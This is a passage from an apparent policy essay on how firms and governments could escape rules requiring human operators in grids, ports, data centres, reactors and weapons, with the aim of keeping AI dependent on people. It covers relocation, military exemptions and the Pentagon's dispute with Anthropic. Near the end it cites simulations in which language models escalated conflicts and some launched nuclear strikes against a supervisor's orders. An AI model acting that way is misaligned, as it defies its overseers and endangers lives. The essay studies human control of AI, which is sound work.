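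The grid is a less obvious case because a utility with a regional monopoly usually recovers its operators' wages from customers through regulated prices, so cutting operators brings its shareholders little lasting gain. A power producer that sells into a competitive market keeps more of the saving, so it would rank higher among the firms that gain from breaking the rule. A threat to shut a grid control room as punishment is hard to believe because the shutdown would also cut off customers. A nuclear regulator's threat to close one station is more credible because other stations can replace its power.

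Two of the rankings could easily change. Ports would move up towards data centres if automated terminals became much faster than staffed ones. Data centres would move down if a state required large ones to hold an operating licence that it could suspend.

### Lobbying openly or cheating quietly

A company that dislikes a mandate can campaign for its repeal or break it in secret, and campaigning is often cheap. The illustrative site would gain $110 million a year from the wages and output together, or $1.1 billion over ten years, so a $20 million campaign for repeal would be worth the money even with a 2% chance of success. The campaign carries no risk of closure, and several companies can share its cost.

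Repealing the rule helps a company less when its rivals are bound by it, because repeal frees them too. If every site then raised its output, prices would fall and customers would get much of the gain. A company that broke the rule alone would keep the whole advantage. Lobbying openly for repeal therefore suits an industry worried about competitors the rule doesn't cover, such as railways competing with trucks. Breaking the rule secretly is more attractive when a company's main rivals must follow it, provided nobody can detect the violation.

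Railways and port employers have mostly contested these rules openly. Railways fought crew rules through courts, ballot measures, regulators and union negotiations, and are now fighting them in Congress. When the House committee added the two-person measure to the highway bill, they publicly objected that it would cost billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Port employers bargained over theirs. The gate in Mobile is the closest either industry has come to a covert breach, and the two sides disputed whether it was one.

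This record is less reassuring for data centres than for trains and docks, where union members work beside the posts that the rules protect. A company considering cheating there would expect someone to notice within days. The record also omits undiscovered breaches, so it cannot show how common they are.

Private aviation is an example of what happens when fewer people are watching. Some older Cessna Citation business jets need two pilots, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave certain training organisations exemptions that let them qualify pilots to fly the jets alone. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA ended the arrangement on 28 September because a review begun in 2024 had found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper flight tests with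 some falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended because they had broken the conditions or not answered the FAA.

The FAA also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of comparable Citations certified for single-pilot flight. Yet pilots who had relied on exemptions already withdrawn may face little punishment, because the agency will handle their past flights under its Compliance Program, which favours correction over penalties.

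These were mostly failures of training and paperwork, which are harder to spot than a missing crew member because a passenger can count the pilots but cannot tell whether a lone pilot's test was genuine. A mandate that depends on certificates would be open to the same cheating, especially at small firms with no union and little public attention.

Companies can also weaken a rule without lobbying or cheating. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. Each step brings a clear saving and little visible loss of control, while staff numbers fall and the remaining procedures come to rely on automation. They offer no data, but the crew histories show something similar. Railway crews shrank from five people to two over about thirty years, with each reduction small enough for a union to persuade its members to accept.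 A mandate that fixes only today's minimum would still allow the next reduction to happen the same way.

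## Relocation to permissive jurisdictions

A company that can't get a staffing rule repealed and won't risk breaking it can try to get outside its reach. It can move the plant to another country, or keep the machine in service and change only its legal registration, as shipowners do. It can also shut its own operation and buy the product from a producer the rule doesn't cover. In that case no one relocates, but production still shifts to places where the rule doesn't apply.

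| Activity | Move the plant | Change the registration | Buy from an unbound producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control room | No | No | Only power imported from a neighbour |
| Freight on public roads | No | No, if the rule covers every truck on the road | No |
| Container port | No | No | Some cargo can land elsewhere |
| Chip plant | Over years | No | Yes |
| Data centre | New sites over a year or more | No | Yes, within days |
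| Cargo ship | Unnecessary | Yes, on paper | Yes, by chartering a foreign ship |

A grid control room could be moved abroad, since its operators already work at a distance, but the power lines can't move, and a regulator can bind whoever operates them. Chip production takes years to move. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Computing jobs can move quickly because they need only data and an available machine. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on American chips they couldn't buy at home.

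### How shipowners escaped crew rules

A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives. Countries with open registries accept ships from owners anywhere, and seafarers' unions call their flags "flags of convenience."

Shipowners had used foreign flags for centuries to get round trade restrictions, as Montero Llácer (2003) recounts in *Open registers*. The modern system grew out of the cost of American crews. A 1915 US law set a 48-hour week and required most of the crew to speak English, while Japanese competitors paid their crews far less. Panama opened its register to foreign owners, and in 1922 a manager whose company had moved its ships there told the New York Herald that the company could now use German officers and Chinese crews at Japanese wages. The US government allowed such transfers, partly because it expected to be able to use Panama's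 ships in a war.

Greek owners followed in the 1930s, after Greece passed a law protecting its seafarers' jobs and wages. According to Montero Llácer, a Greek ship that moved to Panama's registry could cut its crew from 62 to 22 and hire sailors of any nationality.

Liberia opened a ship register to rival Panama's in 1948, run by a company founded by a former US secretary of state, and overtook Panama in tonnage within seven years. Unions organised strikes and boycotts. By 1986 many newly independent countries had opened registers of their own for the fees. That year a United Nations conference adopted a convention requiring a genuine link between a ship and its flag, but it never entered into force.

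The traditional maritime states then weakened their own rules. *Second Registers* (Carlisle, 2009) describes how eleven of them created an extra register, at home or in a dependency, on which owners could hire foreign crews. Between 1983 and 1987, Norway's fleet fell from 34.5 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) to 10.7 million, and the number of its merchant seafarers fell from 18,500 to 9,500, though a slump in shipping probably caused part of the loss. Norway opened its second register in 1987. Ships came back at first, but by 2007 Norwegian owners kept only about 28% of their tonnage on either Norwegian register. Germany opened its second register in 1989, and 209 of its 276 ships had moved there by 1990.

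At the start of 2026, Liberia's ship registry had 447 million deadweight tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together they had about 44% of the world fleet. A year earlier, 70% of the world's tonnage flew a flag other than its owner's, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). The share was 88% for Greek owners, 84% for Japanese owners and 77% for American owners.

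The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* puts the operating costs of open-registry ships 12 to 27% below those of traditional fleets, mainly because crews earn less. Montero Llácer estimated that a crew on a typical North European register cost two to four times as much as one on an open register. The US Maritime Administration found in 2011 that crews on American ships cost about five times as much as foreign crews.

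A national crew rule failed almost completely in shipping because owners could register their ships in another country just by filing paperwork. The ships kept the same owners and called at the same ports.

### What port inspectors recovered

Open registries also threatened safety, because international conventions left enforcement to the flag state and many of these states had no inspectors. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which each inspects a share of the foreign ships in its ports. Other regions copied it. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs any serious fault they find.

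Ship detentions are expensive, and publicity adds to the cost. Carlisle explains that the inspecting countries began ranking flags by their detention records on white, grey and black lists. Cargo owners came to expect delays from ships with badly ranked flags and avoided them, so registers with poor records became somewhat less attractive.

The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes how the large open registers now compete for white-list status. In January 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, found that the five largest open registers each had at most one negative indicator out of 19 (MarineLink, *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table*, 2026). Some of the worst ships have moved to smaller registers. The Cook Islands register grew its tonnage by about 140% in 2024, partly by taking in tankers that were evading sanctions on Iranian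 oil. It had to strike off 37 sanctioned tankers between 2022 and May 2025.

Port inspectors enforce internationally agreed standards, so they cannot make a Liberian-flagged ship calling at Oslo hire Norwegians or pay Norwegian wages. Unions make up for a little of this through pay agreements and their own inspections. In 2025 the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, had agreements covering 14,407 ships under flags of convenience, and its inspectors recovered more than $45.2 million in unpaid wages.

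A major port state can also drive ships out of a foreign register by threatening to ban them. In October 1989 the United States announced that it would ban Panamanian-flagged ships from its ports. The ban never took effect because American troops invaded Panama first, but by April 1990 Panama's register had lost about 9 million tons, nearly a fifth of its fleet, mostly to Liberia.

China used similar pressure in 2026, after Panama's supreme court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports on the canal. Chinese ports detained 274 Panama-flagged ships in April and May, more than in all of 2025, according to PortNews (2026). About 150 large cargo ships left Panama's register in May, compared with fewer than 40 a month early in the year. The chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission accused China of acting "under the guise of port state control" (*Statement of Chairman DiBella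 on China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels*). The Maritime Executive reported that Panama lost about 5% of its tonnage and that detentions fell sharply after talks in Beijing.

States could enforce a minimum crew on ships in their ports, even when the flag state does not require one, provided the states with the biggest ports agreed on the number. This power would also give them leverage in unrelated disputes.

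### How far factories follow lighter rules

Plants are harder to move than registrations, and the best evidence on whether they move comes from environmental law. Economists use "pollution haven effect" for the claim that tightening a rule reduces a polluting industry's investment or net exports in the place that tightens it. The broader "pollution haven hypothesis" is that freer trade makes dirty industry migrate to lax countries overall. The evidence is now fairly good for the effect but weak for the hypothesis. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker, for example, found in 2018 that American manufacturers cut their air pollution mainly by making the same products more cleanly, rather than by leaving dirty production to other countries.

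Several studies measure the effect:

- John Vernon Henderson and Randy Becker, in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), compared American counties that met federal air standards with counties that did not and so faced tighter rules. In heavily polluting industries, the stricter counties got 26 to 45% fewer new plants.
- Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) used a similar comparison for 1972 to 1987. The stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others.
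- Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that the same rules led American multinationals to raise their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.
- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto climate treaty increased the carbon in their imports from countries without them by about 8%.

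Earlier estimates were much lower. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found that environmental regulation had mostly small or statistically insignificant effects on trade and plant location. Much of the difference comes from method. Early studies compared places with strict and lax rules at a single date. But places with a lot of heavy industry tend to adopt strict rules, which makes it look as though strict rules attract factories. Later studies follow the same industry or plant as the rules change. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor did this for American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. For the 20 industries hit hardest by regulation, they attributed more than half of the growth in trade to regulatory costs.

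Greenstone's figure also overstates the loss to the country, because a job that moves from a strict county to a lax one widens the gap between them by two, though the country has lost none. Averages also hide large differences between industries. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found that the industries with the highest pollution costs, such as cement, are often the least mobile, and that mobile industries responded more strongly to these costs.

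Industries that face high compliance costs and can move easily may relocate when rules tighten, as battery recycling did. A 90% cut in the US limit on airborne lead took effect in 2009. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that recycling then shifted to Mexico, and that more babies born near the Mexican plants had low birth weight.

### From smokestacks to staffing

American manufacturers spent less than 1% of their sales on running pollution controls in the mid-2000s. A mandate that required humans only in slow steps would cost about as little, so studies of pollution rules suggest that it would drive away some new plants and few existing ones. A mandate that held up production would cost more than almost any of the rules in these studies, and they offer little evidence of how industry would respond.

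The illustrative data centre in the previous section, with $10 billion of annual revenue, would use about 6.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its required operators would cost $10 million a year, equivalent to paying 0.15 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Industrial power prices vary by several cents between US states, so developers would seldom choose a site because of these wages. If the data centre also lost 1% of its output, the total would rise to about 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a developer would take seriously.

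I expect automated industry to relocate more readily than the pollution studies imply. It would consist mostly of new plants, which Becker and Henderson found most responsive to regulation. Factories also often stay where they are because their skilled workers live nearby, which matters less once few people work there.

No staffing rule for data halls has yet given firms a reason to relocate, but firms do respond to other restrictions. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use, and resumed only selectively from 2022. In the meantime, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the region's largest data-centre clusters. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines for its Memphis data centres just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to a year without a permit.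 xAI had also bought a disused power station there, so the lighter rule may not have been its main reason for choosing the site.

### Driverless trucks in Texas and California

Trucking is the closest current parallel to a human-operation mandate that one state kept and another did not. California barred the testing and deployment of autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, so every heavy truck on its roads needed a driver. Texas let companies run trucks with nobody aboard.

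A disproportionate share of the companies developing driverless trucks were based in California, but they launched in other states. TuSimple, based in San Diego, sent a truck with nobody aboard down an Arizona highway in December 2021. Kodiak, based in Mountain View, began hauling sand without drivers in the West Texas oilfields. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it temporarily put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Texas law did not require one.

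California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy autonomous trucks, and a similar one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban on these trucks, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to operate commercially, a company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 500,000 without one. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish each 500,000-mile phase in 100 days.

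California's final regulations for autonomous vehicles also relaxed the permit requirement for remote staff. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the first draft required a dedicated permit for everyone who assists the vehicles remotely. The final version requires it only for remote drivers, while assistants who advise the software need an ordinary driving licence.

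CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* said the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, and the department described the change as opening the California market. Neither statement proves that relocation caused the reversal. Newsom had already resisted a permanent requirement, and the developers would have lobbied for access wherever they were based.

California's ban on driverless heavy trucks kept drivers in them on the state's roads until 2026. Trucks carrying lettuce out of Salinas had to use the state's highways, so the ban still applied to them after developers moved to Texas. But in Texas the developers could build a record of driverless miles and then present it to California officials as evidence against the ban. A rule requiring human operators in critical infrastructure would face the same problem if a neighbouring jurisdiction's unstaffed plants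 ran for years without an accident.

### Rules inside a federation

States within a federation are unusually vulnerable to companies moving to avoid their rules, because a company can cross the border without meeting a tariff, a new currency or a foreign court. They also have fewer ways to respond than countries do. In 1945 the US Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law limiting the length of trains because it burdened commerce between states. Railways had been breaking up and reassembling trains to comply. But the court upheld crew requirements in the Arkansas cases, and in 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state might similarly ban the sale of computing or chips from unstaffed sites, though inspecting a chip wouldn't show whether the site was staffed when it was made.

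A national government can end the competition between states by setting a minimum standard for all of them. The federal grid standards do this, as does the two-person train rule, which prevents states from attracting railways by allowing one-person crews. But the federal government can also remove a state's rule without replacing it. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a House bill introduced in 2025, would let driverless trucks travel between states with nobody aboard, regardless of state law.

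In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for legislation to override them. Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) explain that the order itself does not displace any state law, and they advise companies to keep complying. The order also directed officials not to propose overriding state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. That exception might protect a law requiring technicians on site, but a law requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions looks much more like the kind the order targets.

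### When leaving defeats the rule

Relocation threatens a mandate least when people must use the service in the state that makes the rule. A state can keep operators in its grid control rooms and drivers on its roads as long as it wants, whatever its neighbours do. It can't keep crews on ships unless other port states agree. For chips and computing, the outcome depends on how much the rule costs firms. A state will probably lose a few new sites if its rule only adds wages, and could lose most of them if the rule slows production, unless the state also penalises imports.

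The risk of self-sufficient AI depends more on which industries relocate than on how much industry does. If 60% of the world's data centres moved to one permissive country, they would still need replacement chips every few years, which could come from plants elsewhere that employ people. If only 5% of world industry moved, but that 5% included power stations, mines, chip plants and the factories that make their tools and robots, the country could have everything an AI population needs to run without people.

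Companies rarely move a whole supply chain to escape one rule. Chip plants depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which depends on specialised suppliers in several countries. A government trying to attract the entire chain would have to offer much more than permission to run without staff.

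## Military and national-security exemptions

A government can exempt itself from a rule requiring human operators, whereas a company has to lobby, cheat or move to escape it. A sceptic might therefore expect the state that made the rule to be the first to defect, even though using an exemption is legal. As with relocation, the damage depends on which industries escape the rule. An unstaffed generator behind a barracks hardly matters, but an exemption covering a whole supply chain could allow self-sufficient AI to develop without anyone breaking the law.

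### How governments word their exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, including private contractors. According to the act's preamble, though, a system built for an army falls under the act if a civilian body starts using it, and a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. Grid software that served a base and the towns around it would therefore have to meet the act's oversight duties.

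The same paragraph leaves national security to the member states, and a government might claim that a whole power grid counts as national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they made telecoms companies hand over data. A similar challenge would be harder under the AI Act, because its phrase about the type of entity rules out the argument that the exemption doesn't apply when a private company does the work.

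The US military has its own rule on human involvement, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Reissued in January 2023, it requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander who chooses the area and time, then releases a weapon that finds its own targets, may satisfy the directive.

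A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some defensive systems from review, such as supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Because the directive is department policy, the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. If a legislature borrowed its requirement for an appropriate level of judgment and applied it to control rooms, a utility could argue that one person met the requirement by authorising a week of automatic switching.

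Trade law gives states even more freedom to decide for themselves when security justifies an exemption. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade permits a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war and the supply of armed forces. The United States maintains that no outside panel may review that judgment. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, though it then accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed, but the appeals body had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

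### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No government has yet had to decide whether to exempt its army from a human-operation mandate. In the closest recent case, a supplier wrote a requirement for human involvement into its contract, and the government tried to punish the supplier for keeping it.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the ban on autonomous warfare is a human requirement in the sense used here. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could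 not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce either ban by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

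The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also feared that the company might alter or disable the model during an operation, though the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. Officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The disagreement was therefore more about who could set the limit than about any planned weapon.

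On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its model without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March the government formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

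Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an "adversary" in one of the two statutes, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system.

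The second case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The statute in this case refers to "any person", and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority therefore did not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at another agency. According to Lin's ruling, that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

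On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction protects the company from the wider ban.

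### What the dispute means for a mandate

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that it was punishing constitutionally protected speech. The appeals court concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal "to contractually authorize" the two uses (April order, as printed by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The appeals court's reading is worse for a firm that wants to keep a human requirement, because it means that refusal alone can justify exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use this power against other domestic firms whose restrictions get in its way. These might include a company that sells control software to military bases with a built-in step that waits for an operator. However, the statute covers what the government buys, so it would not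 apply to a private utility's own control room.

The case only partly supports the claim about states. The Pentagon did not break a US law, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. That gap made the demand for "all lawful uses" so broad. If Congress had required human approval for lethal strikes, a contract allowing every lawful use would have left that requirement in force, and Anthropic would have had much less to defend. A mandate that binds the military is therefore much stronger than a supplier's terms, which last only until the customer switches suppliers.

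The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier, so a complete victory for Anthropic would not have kept the company's limits in force on the battlefield.

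A military that refuses to be bound by a rule may still keep people in charge for years while insisting on the freedom to stop. The US military said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI in this year's conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A rival state could not rely on that practice, because it might change overnight without outsiders knowing.

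### Reactors outside the ordinary licence

Civilian infrastructure comes under a military exemption when a government decides that it serves defence. American nuclear power is the clearest example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally licenses civilian reactors and their operators. Its standard rule requires a plant with one reactor running to have at least four licensed operators on site each shift, two of them senior. No other part of the power industry has a stricter requirement for human operators.

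On 23 May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, which expanded two routes around that licence. One ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories. Private companies build and pay for these reactors, and the department authorises them under its own powers. Another directed the Army, acting as regulator, to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. Under the Army's programme, Janus, private companies would own and operate the reactors.

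Neither route eliminates human operators. Energy Department rules have long required the contractors that run its reactors to train and certify their own operators, whereas the NRC would examine each candidate itself. The department can also change its requirements more freely than the NRC can. In January 2026 NPR reported that officials had privately rewritten the department's safety orders for the new reactors, cutting hundreds of pages, including a requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. The department said the changes would reduce unnecessary regulation without compromising safety. Whatever their effect on safety, the department was deciding which experts the reactors needed while under orders to build them quickly.

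Builders of small reactors also have a reason to want fewer operators. A data centre drawing one gigawatt could take its power from one large reactor or from 100 reactors of 10 megawatts each. If the NRC's standard rule applied separately to each small reactor, the 100 reactors would need 400 operators per shift, compared with four for the large one. The NRC has approved lower numbers for new designs, but it first requires the company to show that fewer people can do the job.

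The order on national security directed the Energy Department to put privately funded reactors on its land to power AI infrastructure, and to have the first running within 30 months. It also directed the department to start designating AI data centres located at or working with its sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. In July 2025 the department chose four sites for data centres and power plants, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Aalo Atomics, one of the companies in the test programme, plans an experimental data centre next to its 10-megawatt reactor in Idaho.

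Most of the nuclear power that AI companies have contracted for still needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting to supply Microsoft. A 1974 law requires an NRC licence for a demonstration reactor that feeds a utility's system or is meant to prove a design's commercial value, so Energy Department authorization is a poor basis for a large private power business unless Congress changes that law. Military authorization is more flexible because its scope depends on what the government calls a defence need.

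Through either route, a state can step outside its own rule without repealing it, though this can happen slowly. The licence still matters when there are only a few test reactors, but each one that runs safely with a smaller crew will help the industry argue for smaller crews everywhere, much as driverless miles in Texas helped truck developers argue their case in California.

### Why people still control nuclear launch

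The strongest evidence against the claim that states are the first to defect from rules on human control is their policy on nuclear weapons, the weapons they value most. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can replace a posture review, but the practice of human control is much older than the review and has survived changes of government.

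Launching nuclear weapons faster gains a country little. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and submarines at sea can retaliate long after an attack, so a country keeps its deterrent even if an officer takes a minute to turn a key. A mistaken launch, however, could start a nuclear war. In November 1979 a training tape made American air-defence computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radar and satellite data, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

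The United States keeps two officers on duty in each of its 45 launch centres for land-based missiles. Staffing these 90 posts costs roughly $90 million a year, assuming five people per post at $200,000 each. If automating the posts raised the yearly chance of an accidental war by one in 100,000, and the war would destroy $100 trillion of wealth, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. That is about eleven times the saving, and it does not include deaths.

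For a substation, the same calculation favors removing the staff. Staffing one around the clock costs about $500,000 a year. If leaving it empty raised the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by one in 1,000, the expected loss would be only $50,000 a year. The calculation omits the operator's contribution to keeping AI dependent on people, because no single substation has much effect on that dependence. Nuclear launch therefore shows that militaries will keep people where one error would plainly be catastrophic for the country that makes it, but it gives much less reason to think they would keep people in power plants.

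Even for nuclear weapons, the argument that speed requires automation can be challenged. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argued that faster missiles were leaving leaders too little time to decide, and that the United States might need an automated response system. The Soviet Union had built something close to one, known as Perimeter, so that it could retaliate after losing its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the final step to a small crew in a bunker.

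AI could also make that crew, or the president, a nominal operator. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's plan for joint command uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information, and includes nuclear command among the systems it will connect. They cite simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five initially escalated the conflict, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were prompted simulations, and nobody proposes letting such models launch real weapons. But a president who sees only a model's summary of an attack depends on the model almost as much as if it controlled the launch. The 2022 review's wording on "informing" decisions is therefore as important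 as its promise about carrying them out.

### Keeping an exemption narrow

Supporters of a mandate can argue that it would never pass without some military exemption. Defence ministries can lobby through their ministers and have secrets to protect, and few legislators want to vote against them. France pressed for a broad security exclusion during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the governments that secured it then accepted duties covering hospitals, employers and utilities. With such an exemption, a state could let its missile-defence guns fire automatically and would lose little by keeping people at its civilian substations.

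This is a good argument for exempting weapons, but not for exempting everything the military uses. American bases consume roughly 1% of the country's electricity, so exempting them would leave nearly all of the grid under the mandate. Data centres used about 4.4% in 2023, and their share has been growing. If a government classed them all as defence facilities, the exemption would cover more than five times as much power, including the machines that it is most important to keep dependent on people.

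An expiry date alone would not prevent overuse of a national-security exemption if the official who grants it also decides whether its conditions are met. The US Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for two years at a time, after determining that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption serves national security. In April 2025 Trump used that power for dozens of coal-fired power stations, arguing that the country needed their electricity.

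Several limits would make a military exemption harder to stretch:

- The exemption should cover only sites that serve the military exclusively, as the EU's wording does. A power station that also feeds the public grid, or a data centre that also sells computing to civilian customers, would keep its operators. Otherwise one defence contract could free a whole site.
- Secrecy should excuse a base from public inspection, but not from having staff. An inspector with security clearance could count the people there and report totals to a legislative committee.
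- The law should state facts that a court can check, and avoid phrases like "which it considers necessary". The two rulings on Anthropic came out differently largely because one statute mentioned an "adversary" and the other "any person".
- An agency that builds or buys a plant should not also decide how many people it needs. The NRC or a similar body could set the staffing even where the Army owned the reactor.
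- A cap should limit exempt sites to a small share of national power and computing capacity, and no exemption should cover chip plants or factories that make robots.
- An agency that dislikes a supplier's human-approval step should be free to buy elsewhere, but not to bar the supplier from other customers.

The cap may matter most, because it would work even if officials interpreted every other limit loosely. It would also be the hardest to pass, because a government would have to accept a fixed ceiling before it knew what the next war required. Courts may hesitate to enforce the other limits. When the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States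 Department of War*. A court that reasoned the same way about a power station would probably accept the government's account of what defence requires.

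## Suspension in war and emergency

Even a mandate with no military exemption would probably include a power to suspend it, because no government wants a staffing rule to cause a blackout when half the operators are ill or at the front. Unlike a permanent exemption, a suspension comes with a promise that the rule will return. British governments made that promise to the trade unions in both world wars, but the old rules came back only after the first.

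### The pledge of 1915

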